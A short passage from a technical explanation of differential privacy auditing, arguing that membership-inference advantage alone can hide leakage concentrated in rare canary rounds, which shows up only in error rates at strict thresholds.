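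This audit also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on advantage alone. Because the canary takes part in only one member round in ten, the highest possible advantage in the simplified model is about 0.04, which looks harmless. The formula for pure privacy would allow 0.69 at the same ε. The leakage is concentrated in rare rounds with strong evidence, so it shows up only in the error rates at a very strict threshold.
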